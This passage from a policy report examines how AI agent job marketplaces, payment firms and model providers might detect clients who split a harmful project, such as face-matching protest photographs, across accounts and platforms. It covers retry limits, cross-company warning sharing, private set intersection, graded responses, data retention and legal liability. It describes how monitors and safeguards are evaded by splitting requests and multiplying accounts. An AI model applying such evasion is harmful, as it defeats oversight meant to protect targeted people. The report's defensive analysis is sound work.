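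Even an honest rating may not show whether a client's project is harmful. The agents and owners who rate a client know whether the client paid on time and wrote clear briefs, and Zittrain's client could do both. Reputation is more useful if it also covers what the platform has checked, such as whether earlier jobs matched the purpose the client gave.

### Limits on retries

In the example used with the formula, cutting the attempts per piece from sixteen to one lowers the attack success rate from 99% to 80%. That is a worthwhile gain for a simple rule, but most attacks still succeed. Retries also help the client more than the monitor, because each decision shows the client what is allowed, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether it blocked the right person.

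A retry limit has to cover all of a client's accounts. *STAR* (2026) is a system that limits how often each registered user can log in, without revealing the user's identity. If each user gets K logins, an attacker who has registered N users gets K × N. Retries multiply in the same way, so a retry limit depends on identity checks, deposits or something else that keeps N small.

OpenAI sets limits for each organisation and project, and advises developers to set limits for individual users, with a hard cap or a manual review for those who exceed them. Manual review is better for retries on a job marketplace, because honest clients often resubmit a job when their first brief was unclear, and a hard cap would shut them out. After two refusals, the platform could send the job to a human reviewer.

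### Controlling where the output goes

A platform can also restrict what clients can do with the results, without determining who owns the accounts. Sun and colleagues mention closed environments for running software, narrow permissions and controlled release of answers. These measures avoid the two-worlds problem because a client can't combine answers that never leave the platform.

For the photograph job, the platform could keep the pictures and matches in its own workspace. It would send each match to a verified family-tracing service and tell the client only the number of matches. A real relief organisation could still reunite families this way, but Zittrain's client would get nothing useful, however many accounts it used.

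Output control works only for jobs where the client doesn't need to hold the answer. Clients who order a translation or software usually have to take it away, and they can copy any result they can read. Honest clients would also have to trust the platform with files they might prefer to keep confidential, and an encrypted marketplace such as OKX's couldn't offer the service without giving up some of its encryption. For a few kinds of sensitive work, though, it could protect people even when every other check has failed, and a newcomer could use it without a deposit, a waiting period or a reputation.

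## Sharing warnings between platforms, payment firms and model providers

If Zittrain's client sends a third of the photographs to each of three marketplaces, the companies can detect the whole project only by pooling some of their records. Banks already have a legal arrangement for sharing records, and suppliers of synthetic DNA face much the same problem. AI developers have begun to exchange warnings, but the arrangements they have announced don't include job platforms.

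### What the companies could share

| What they share | Who holds it | What a match suggests | What it reveals about honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identifiers, such as phone numbers and device codes | Job platforms | One person behind accounts on several platforms | Which platforms a person uses |
| Payment details | Payment firms, and platforms that take cards | One payer behind several accounts | What a client spends, and on which services |
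| Job fingerprints, such as hashes of files | Model providers, and platforms that can read the files | The same material in several jobs | That two firms are working with the same files |
| A description of a campaign | Whoever investigated it | The same pattern elsewhere | Very little, if it names nobody |

The safest first step is to share a description of the suspicious work. One marketplace could tell the others that somebody is ordering face comparisons against pictures of a single crowd and calling it disaster relief. The others could then search their own records without learning the name of any client. They would exchange identifiers only if a second marketplace found something similar. But a vague description can cast suspicion on every relief organisation that orders such work.

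Hashing alone gives identifiers such as phone numbers little protection. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer can hash them all in well under a day. Anyone who receives a list of hashed numbers can recover the originals by matching the hashes, unless the companies mix in a secret key.

### How American banks share suspicions

*Beyond AML*, by the law firm Sidley, describes a banking problem that closely resembles a split project. A transfer or login may look ordinary to one bank but suspicious when combined with information held by other banks.

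Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions voluntarily share information with each other. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, describes it as a safe harbour that protects institutions from civil liability when they do so. On 12 June 2026, FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet on Section 314(b). The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the new version confirms that institutions may share information in real time.

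The U.S. Department of the Treasury lists examples of what financial institutions may share with each other about suspected fraud, including internet addresses, logins from places far apart, and several accounts with the same or similar identifying details. The last of these would be an equally useful clue on a job marketplace. A payment firm that qualifies as a financial institution could pass such clues to another institution, but an ordinary marketplace could not take part in this sharing.

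A bank can send a warning about a customer without knowing that the recipient has the same customer. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains that the recipient may use the information to decide whether to open an account. This helps against a client who moves on after being caught, because the warning can reach the next bank before the client does. However, a mistaken warning can also reach banks that an honest customer has never used.

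Many banks have been wary of sharing despite the legal protection because they weren't confident that it covered them, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. FinCEN says in its new fact sheet that suspected fraud is covered, but no court has tested that reading of the law. Treasury's announcement gives no figures for how much crime the sharing has prevented, so section 314(b) is better evidence that such a scheme can exist than that it works.

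### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements' *Project Aurora* (2023) measured what pooling data might achieve, though only in a simulation. The bank, which serves central banks, generated artificial payment records and planted money-laundering schemes in them. The data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the bank's *Project Aurora Phase 2*.

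The researchers compared three views of the payments: one institution's, one country's, and several countries' combined. They then tested four ways for institutions to collaborate without exposing their raw records. In three of them, institutions encrypted the personal details and added random noise to the transaction data before pooling them. In the fourth, called federated learning, each institution kept its records and helped train a shared detection model by sending only adjustments to the model.

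The table compares these arrangements with the fixed rules that a single institution might use by itself.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled within each country | About 60% | Close to the best result |
| Pooled across borders | About 75% | About 80%, the best result |
| Pooled within each country, with a model trained jointly across borders | About 70% | Close to the best result |
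| No pooling, with a jointly trained model | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

The best arrangement found up to three times as many launderers as the fixed rules did, but it used machine learning as well as pooled data, so pooling may not account for the whole gain. The false-positive results help to separate the two effects. Compared with the fixed rules, machine learning removed about 40% of false positives when it used a single institution's data, and about 75% when it used pooled national data. Pooling therefore seems to have made a large difference of its own.

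Federated learning looks much less promising for detecting split jobs. It removed no more false positives than machine learning inside one institution, and the researchers found that it could miss the links between launderers. A defender on a job marketplace mainly needs to find links like these.

Results would probably be worse outside the simulation. The researchers chose the patterns that the simulated laundering followed, and the best models were trained on records already labelled as criminal or legitimate, whereas marketplaces have hardly any confirmed split projects to use as training data. Payments also have standard fields, such as payer, payee and amount, while two marketplaces may describe the same photograph job in completely different words.

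The researchers first tried to encrypt everything in a form that computers can analyse without decryption, but the encrypted data were too large to handle. So they encrypted only the sensitive identifiers and added noise to the rest. The project's second phase is meant to bring the findings closer to real use.

### Orders divided between DNA suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order often check both the order and the customer. Regulators worry that a customer could split an order between suppliers, because each supplier would then check only its own part against its own records.

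In 2024, the White House science office issued a framework that asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. It relied on funding rather than a general ban, telling federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed it. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework. The UK's voluntary guidance of October 2024 asks for similar checks. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty.

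These measures mainly specify what each supplier should check. A common standard is still useful because it leaves customers with fewer lax suppliers to choose from. When Amazon enforced its rules, crowd-work clients seem to have moved to lax sites. But if a customer splits a harmful project among ten suppliers, each may still see only a harmless part, even if they all run the same checks.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA share some screening systems, but that isn't the same as pooling their orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common screening protocol for its members. SecureDNA, a free screening service, lets suppliers check orders in encrypted form. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers, so officials evidently thought existing arrangements fell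 short.

Companies and government also lack established ways to share information about AI and biology. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that for biological risks, "pre-established mechanisms for government-industry information sharing do not exist". Companies and officials have built channels for cyber attacks because these are common, but biological cases are rare and the relevant intelligence is often secret.

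### What AI developers exchange

The main channel between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security.

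The Forum deliberately kept the agreement's scope narrow. It argues that vague arrangements give members too much information they can't use, while the people who need a particular warning may never get it. The narrow scope is sensible, but it leaves out much of what a job marketplace would need. Members could warn each other about a new way of splitting requests to get past a model's safeguards. But a client who orders ordinary face comparisons isn't attacking the model, so a warning about that client would probably fall outside the agreement.

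The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (updated February 2026) reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It doesn't report how many warnings members shared or how many accounts they closed as a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (November 2025) had found the details of how members used the agreement unclear, and the later update only partly answers that criticism.

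The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. The plan does not mention job platforms or payment firms. Amazon, a member, knows the crowd-work business because it created Mechanical Turk, but the agreement concerns frontier models rather than abuse of job sites.

Published threat reports reach a wider audience because any marketplace can read them without joining anything. The Future of Life Institute lists seven from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025, and Anthropic publishes them too. But the reports are slow to come out, and some of the warnings in Anthropic's 2026 report were at least eight months old when it appeared. They help a platform learn what to look for, but come too late to catch a client who leaves the same day.

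In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Kitson (2026), who relays this from a Bloomberg report in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, doesn't mention any sharing of information about suspicious accounts. Companies clearly share some information privately, since Anthropic used information from other companies to trace the networks that were copying Claude, but none of the three has announced a standing agreement on coordinated accounts.

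### Competition law

Competitors who discuss their customers and decide together whom to refuse can look like a cartel. Lawfare argues that a cautious company may decline to cooperate merely because it thinks antitrust enforcers might act. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify model copying. The members had not discussed how to counter it.

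That is good first-hand evidence that the law holds some companies back. The article's wider claim, that antitrust fears are a central reason for the lack of cooperation, deserves more caution because its authors helped develop a bill on the subject. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalry may also contribute. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they had legal protection (quoted in Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

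The United States has dealt with this problem before, for warnings about cyber attacks. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate warnings. Many firms were still worried because the statement didn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, and Congress passed a specific exemption the following year. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps the law's liability protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and that industry groups want them extended to 2035.

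The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would create a similar exemption for AI. Job platforms and payment firms could use it too, because it isn't limited to AI developers. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to address one of the listed risks. These include chemical, biological and cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and uses of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threaten U.S. national security.

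The list doesn't include ordinary fraud. Even Zittrain's project might not qualify. Its imagined client is the Iranian government, but identifying protesters in Iran may not threaten US national security. The bill also doesn't protect boycotts. Marketplaces could warn each other about a client who is helping to build a weapon, but agreeing that they would all refuse that client might be riskier than each deciding to do so separately.

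The bill's prospects are uncertain. Kitson said in September that it was reportedly part of a defence act, while Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes an exemption that senators had secured earlier in the year and "sought" to add. AI companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Opposition to that request may hurt modest proposals for sharing warnings, especially because the Senate bill would also protect some coordinated delays.

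Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration. An article in ProMarket favours this route to keep security coalitions from turning into cartels. An article in Just Security objects that a review often takes months. That would be far too slow to repeat for each new warning, but marketplaces could submit the rules of a permanent scheme once, before it starts.

### Privacy, secrecy and mistaken accusations

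Even with an exemption from competition law, a company would need a legal basis under EU data-protection law to share personal data, and could share no more than it needs to. The law can still apply to an encrypted or scrambled identifier, because somebody may be able to link it to a person. The Bank for International Settlements considers legal clarity on this point crucial for schemes like Aurora.

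Commercial secrecy is a simpler obstacle. A marketplace's client list is among its most valuable possessions, and the other members of a sharing scheme would include its competitors. Job fingerprints can be sensitive even without client names, because a competitor with a copy of an unannounced product's design could use them to check whether someone had hired agents to work on it.

The greatest danger for honest clients is that many companies will act on one company's mistake. Banks already tend to report too much and to drop customers who might cause trouble, as the Aurora report notes, because regulators punish them for missing a criminal. A marketplace that received a warning would have a similar incentive to turn the client away without checking, since losing one customer costs it very little. If one monitor wrongly flagged a human rights group, the group could then be shut out of every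 marketplace without knowing why.

Warnings can also seem to confirm each other when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose marketplace A reports a client, marketplace B suspends the account because of the report, and A takes the suspension as proof that it was right. To prevent this, each warning should include its source, its date and the observation behind it, such as "ordered 20,000 comparisons after stating 200". The recipient can't check a bare conclusion such as "suspected surveillance client".

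### Matching records without exchanging client lists

A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the entries that their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, marketplace A converts each identifier x into a number H(x) and raises it to a secret power a. Marketplace B does the same to its own list with a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's list. Since

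(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a,

an identifier on both lists ends up as the same number, whichever marketplace started with it. The arithmetic takes place in a number system where nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers from the results. The method finds only exact matches, so a client with a different phone number on each marketplace would escape. A dishonest marketplace could also add guessed identifiers to its list to find out whether they are on the other one.

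Most of the clients the marketplaces had in common would be honest, so the marketplaces should not match their whole client lists. They could match only the clients that both had flagged separately. As an invented example, suppose 200,000 honest clients and 100 harmful ones use both marketplaces, and each marketplace flags 1% of the honest clients and 60% of the harmful ones. If the two monitors' flags are statistically independent, the match would return about 20 honest clients and 36 harmful ones. If both monitors flag exactly the same clients, it would return 2,000 honest clients and 60 harmful ones.

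| How the two monitors behave | Honest clients flagged by both | Harmful clients flagged by both | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their flags are unrelated | 20 | 36 | 64% |
| They flag exactly the same clients | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

Real monitors would fall somewhere between these extremes, and closer to the second if both marketplaces use the same monitoring software.

This kind of matching would still miss a client who avoids suspicion on every marketplace, as Zittrain's client might by splitting the photographs among three of them. To catch that client, the marketplaces would have to combine their totals for everyone who orders face comparisons, including honest clients. Each marketplace could send a trusted intermediary a coded identifier and a monthly count for each client, and the intermediary would report back only when a client's combined total passed a limit.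 The marketplaces would learn nothing about each other's clients below that limit, but the intermediary would become an attractive target for thieves and governments.

Trusted intermediaries already exist. The Frontier Model Forum plays this role for AI developers, and the Aurora report gives Transaction Monitoring Netherlands as an example of a shared service for monitoring bank payments. Private set intersection is less tested in this setting, and the Aurora report only recommended it for future study. Hersman and several US policy institutes want stronger channels between AI companies and the government, including a central "fusion" point for information about AI risks. Such a centre could add intelligence that no company has. For job marketplaces, though, it would be safer for an independent body to hold client records, because some of the honest clients who most need protection are hiding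 from a government.

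## Acting on a suspicion

Warnings from other companies and flags from a platform's own monitor are seldom proof of wrongdoing. At the error rates researchers have measured, fewer than one flag in 200 might be correct. A platform therefore needs some responses mild enough to use on clients who are probably innocent, and should reserve harsher ones for cases with stronger evidence.

### From a question to a police report

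| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost to an honest client | Can the platform undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the client | One flag, or one file that doesn't fit the stated purpose | A few minutes | Yes |
| Hold delivery or payment | No answer, or an answer that the files contradict | A delay, which may ruin urgent work | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Send the job to a human reviewer | Sensitive material and a doubt that the client hasn't cleared up | More delay, and a stranger reads the files | No, once someone has read them |
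| Refuse further work | A reviewer finds the explanation implausible | Finding another supplier in mid-project | Yes, if the client hasn't left |
| Close the account | Specific evidence of a harmful project or a false identity | Lost ratings, contacts and income | Partly |
| Report to the authorities | Credible evidence of a serious crime | An investigation, perhaps an arrest | No |

The evidence needed to justify a response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let C be the harm the response does to an honest client, and H the harm it prevents when the client is malicious. The response is worthwhile if the probability that the client is malicious is above C / (C + H).

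In the invented example of the photograph job, a malicious client causes $2,000 of harm. A question costs an honest client 50 cents and stops 30% of malicious ones, so H is $600 and asking is worthwhile if the chance that the client is malicious is above about 0.08%. If closing an honest client's account costs that client $500, and closing a malicious one always stops the harm, the threshold for a ban is 20%. A flag that is right once in 200 times (0.5%) therefore justifies a question but falls far short of justifying a ban. If half of the malicious clients carried on elsewhere after being banned, the threshold for a ban would rise to a third.

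Holding delivery is usually more useful than holding payment, because nobody can take a result back once the client has it. The client's money is already in escrow, so freezing it mostly hurts the owner of the agent that did the work. Under the draft standard ERC-8183, a long hold could run past the job's deadline and end in a refund for a malicious client. Direct calls through x402 may finish in seconds, which leaves no time for a hold.

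OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes graded responses to possible violence. Software flags accounts, and trained staff read the flagged activity in context. OpenAI can ban an account and extend the ban to the same person's other accounts. It investigates a few cases more deeply and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. That test suits threats of violence better than split projects, because a single piece of a split project rarely looks like an imminent risk.

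EU law requires a service that stores users' content to tell the authorities promptly if it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. In Zittrain's example, though, the client is the government, so a report to the local police would go to the client. The platform would have to report to the authorities in its own country instead.

### What to tell the client

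A platform should normally explain its decision so that an honest client can correct a mistake. But if investigators are still collecting evidence, an explanation can alert the client, who can then delete files and change accounts. An explanation can also reveal how to avoid detection. For example, a client who learns that a shared payment card linked ten accounts can use a different card for each account next time.

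American banks work under a strict version of this rule. A bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, and nobody at the bank may reveal that the report exists. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), they must refuse to disclose it even under subpoena. FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) lists criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. FinCEN explains elsewhere that the bank isn't liable to the customer for filing the report or keeping it secret.

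Banks had asked regulators what they could tell customers without breaking the secrecy rule on suspicious activity reports, and FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) answered them in September. A bank may ask what a payment is for and discuss its date, amount and parties. It may also say that it is restricting or closing an account because of suspected fraud. The customer might guess that a report exists, but the bank doesn't break the rule by giving these facts.

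A job platform could divide its information in the same way. It could tell the client which job caused the problem and what didn't match, but not disclose any report or how it linked the accounts. It can't count on the same legal protection, which covers financial institutions. FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited* applies the secrecy rule and the protection to money services businesses too, so a payment firm may have legal protection that the job platform lacks.

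Banks may also warn customers that they could be unknowingly taking part in a fraud, as some "money mules" do when they pass on stolen funds for somebody else. A platform could send a similar warning to the owners of agents that worked on a suspicious project.

### Reasons, complaints and appeals in the EU

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a service to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it suspends payments, access or an account because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. A hold on escrow money, like a ban, could therefore trigger this duty. The reasons need only be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, so the platform can identify the job and the rule without publishing its monitor's thresholds.

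Article 17 is hard to apply to split projects because it concerns restrictions based on the content a user provided, and each job in a split project may be acceptable on its own. If a platform closes a client's account because of the overall pattern, the client might not be entitled to a statement under this wording, though the platform would be wise to give one anyway.

The client can complain to the platform for free, and qualified staff must supervise the decision, not just software. The client can also go to a certified outside body. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, that body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision isn't binding. The platform pays the fees if it loses, and the client pays little or nothing. Small firms are exempt from the complaint rules, but they still have to give reasons.

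The Act also requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. They must consider how much of it there was, its share of everything the user posted, how serious it was and, where possible, what the user intended. This duty will rarely apply to a split project, since hardly any of its jobs would be manifestly illegal.

### Who does what, and what they keep

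| Party | What it should do | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Compare the files with the brief, stop if they conflict, and tell its owner | The brief, its questions, the answers, and why it stopped |
| Owner | Set limits in advance, decide referred jobs, and warn the platform | Logs sorted by client, the agent's instructions at the time, and hashes of delivered work |
| Platform | Link accounts, hold or refuse work, hear appeals, and make most of the reports | Job postings, including withdrawn ones, payment links, flags, and who decided what on which evidence |
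| Model provider | Look for patterns across owners' accounts, and question or suspend owners | Flagged content, and any client codes that owners pass on |

The platform handles most of the response because it controls the client's account and can ask the client for an explanation. The model provider's strongest measure is to suspend the agent's owner, which also stops the owner's work for honest clients. An agent shouldn't report a client to the police on its own, because it has seen only one piece of the project and a malicious client could plant false evidence to make it accuse somebody else.

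To reconstruct a split project, an investigator needs the content of jobs that looked harmless at the time, which model providers generally delete first. OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives a 30-day limit for its API, but content that its software flags as a violation can be kept for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven. The content of an unflagged job is therefore normally deleted within a month, even if it would have explained the rest of the project.

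Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company has to keep requests for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many of them. Staff can't read the stored requests by default, and a tamper-proof log records every access. According to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, customers still objected, companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models, and Anthropic dropped the requirement in less than three months.

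Both companies have since proposed ways to link requests without holding the data. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the records stay in the customer's cloud storage, Anthropic's software scans them, and any flags go to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem, though the customer can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that when OpenAI announced this in August, outsiders had no way to verify that it could trace patterns without its staff reading the content.

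These designs suit a bank that wants to watch its own employees, but they suit agents for hire much less well, because the "customer" is then the agent's owner. The owner would hold the evidence and decide whether to share it, even though they earn money from the suspicious job.

A better compromise for marketplaces would be to delete ordinary content on schedule but keep hashes and a one-line description of each job for longer. Once a reviewer opened a case, the platform would stop deleting that client's records and ask the owners involved to do the same. Investigators couldn't recover content that had already been deleted, but the remaining records would show them which jobs to ask about.

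### Responsibility for one unwitting piece

The law is fairly clear that someone who gets an unaware person to carry out a crime is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. Lawyers call the unaware person an innocent agent. In a classic English case from 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine for the baby. A child in the house gave it to the baby, and the mother was guilty of murder. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so a court would probably treat it as a tool and still find the client guilty.

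The owner of an agent that did one piece usually faces much less legal risk. Helping with a crime is normally a crime only if the helper knows what they are helping with or intends to help. An owner who believed that the photographs were for a relief organisation would lack that knowledge. But the test varies between countries and offences, and some laws don't require knowledge. US sanctions law, for example, allows civil penalties against people who didn't know that a deal was forbidden.

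Owners can't protect themselves by deliberately avoiding the truth, because courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that a person must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An owner who notices the same crowd in thousands of photographs and then switches off the agent's logs comes close to meeting both conditions. Carelessness, such as never opening the logs, isn't enough.

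The owner's legal position is less clear if the agent noted in its log that a job looked like surveillance and the owner never read the note. The law often treats employers as knowing what their employees learn at work, but it is an open question whether courts will extend this to software.

Civil courts can hold people responsible for carelessness, usually when they failed to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen. Providing an ordinary service to someone who misuses it is often not enough to make the provider responsible. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist group's attack by letting its supporters use their platforms.

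Courts are now considering what an AI company must do after it has noticed a danger. OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account over gun violence in June 2025 but didn't tell the police, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province sued in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but didn't meet its higher internal standard for contacting the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has held an AI company to a duty to act on a danger it has noticed.

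*오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a lawyer's column in the Korean press, points out that a company's internal standard doesn't settle what the law requires. It adds that a company that looks for danger may carry more responsibility than one that never looks, which could discourage companies from looking. It recommends deciding in advance who will judge a threat and by what criteria, and keeping an unalterable record of each decision. This is good advice for marketplaces too, but outsiders may struggle to get such records. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to hand over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

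Some legal scholars have proposed rules for AI agents that are not current law. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would judge an agent's behaviour by objective standards such as reasonable care, because software has no intentions for a court to examine. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have argued for agents designed to refuse illegal work. This second proposal would do little about split projects, because an agent that obeyed the law could still do a small job such as comparing two photographs.

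### False alarms, blocked researchers and clients who leave

Human review is the most likely bottleneck. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts and 398,000 appeals between January and June 2026. At five minutes each, the appeals alone would occupy more than 30 people full time. A small marketplace has far fewer clients but may have only one or two reviewers. It can have software ask the first question and send reviewers only the cases that remain doubtful. Reviewers should start with sensitive work that is about to be delivered, because a decision made after delivery is useless.

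Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure is the true error rate, because some people banned by mistake never appeal, and presumably most operators of fake accounts don't either. The figures also don't show how many of the successful appeals came from researchers or security testers.

Those groups are particularly exposed because their work resembles an attack, and real attackers pretend to be testers, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. A mistake can also affect a whole organisation. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* relays a Tom's Hardware report that the Argentine startup Belo lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts after what the company described as a vague notice. Anthropic vets some organisations in advance and gives them a version of its model without the general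 version's extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A marketplace could similarly ask security testers for written permission from the owner of each system they test. Independent researchers will find vetting harder than universities or large firms do, so they should be able to qualify through a named sponsor.

Strict monitoring also drives some clients away. Crowdturfing seems to have moved from Mechanical Turk to sites with laxer rules, and Microsoft's reaction to Anthropic's retention policy shows that honest customers may leave too. Harmful clients can also download a model and run it privately, where no provider or marketplace can monitor or stop them. This may be all they need for simple work such as comparing faces.

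Leaving the marketplace has drawbacks for clients with harder work. The small Llama model without safety training, for example, completed none of Kothamasu and colleagues' tasks. Stronger downloadable models will do better, but a client who runs one needs suitable computers and some skill, and loses the convenience of hiring agents that already work. Monitoring can therefore delay or shrink some projects even if it can't prevent them all. We don't know how many, because a marketplace can't follow the clients who leave.

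### How a platform can tell whether its system works

The number of bans is a poor measure of success. Anthropic reported 11.4 million, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year, but the increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a few enormous networks of fake accounts. Police referrals are no easier to interpret. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. Nobody can say whether 200 was too many or too few without knowing how many cases OpenAI's staff reviewed, or how many referrals the police found useful.

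A platform can't measure its recall directly, because it doesn't know about the projects it missed. It can estimate recall by hiring people to post harmless imitations of split projects. If the monitor catches 35 of 50 imitations, the estimate is 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. The result applies only to projects like the imitations, so the platform should keep changing the imitations and use testers who didn't build the monitor.

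A marketplace should also review a random sample of clients whom nobody flagged. If 1,000 such clients all turn out to be honest, the share of harmful clients is probably below 0.3%. A marketplace with 100,000 clients could still have up to 300 harmful ones, and reviewers may fail to recognise a split project even when they examine it.

Other useful measures are cheaper to collect:

- The share of flags that reviewers confirm, and how often two reviewers disagree about the same case.
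- How much of a project the client had received before the first hold.
- How long honest clients wait for a decision, including the slowest tenth.
- The share of holds and bans that clients appeal, the share reversed, and whether small or new clients do worse.
- How many banned clients return under another account.
- How many honest clients abandon a job after a question or an identity check.

The platform should report these results separately for each kind of work, because an overall average could hide very poor results on photographs of people behind good results on table formatting. It should also repeat the imitation projects whenever it changes its monitor or the agents on the marketplace switch to newer models.
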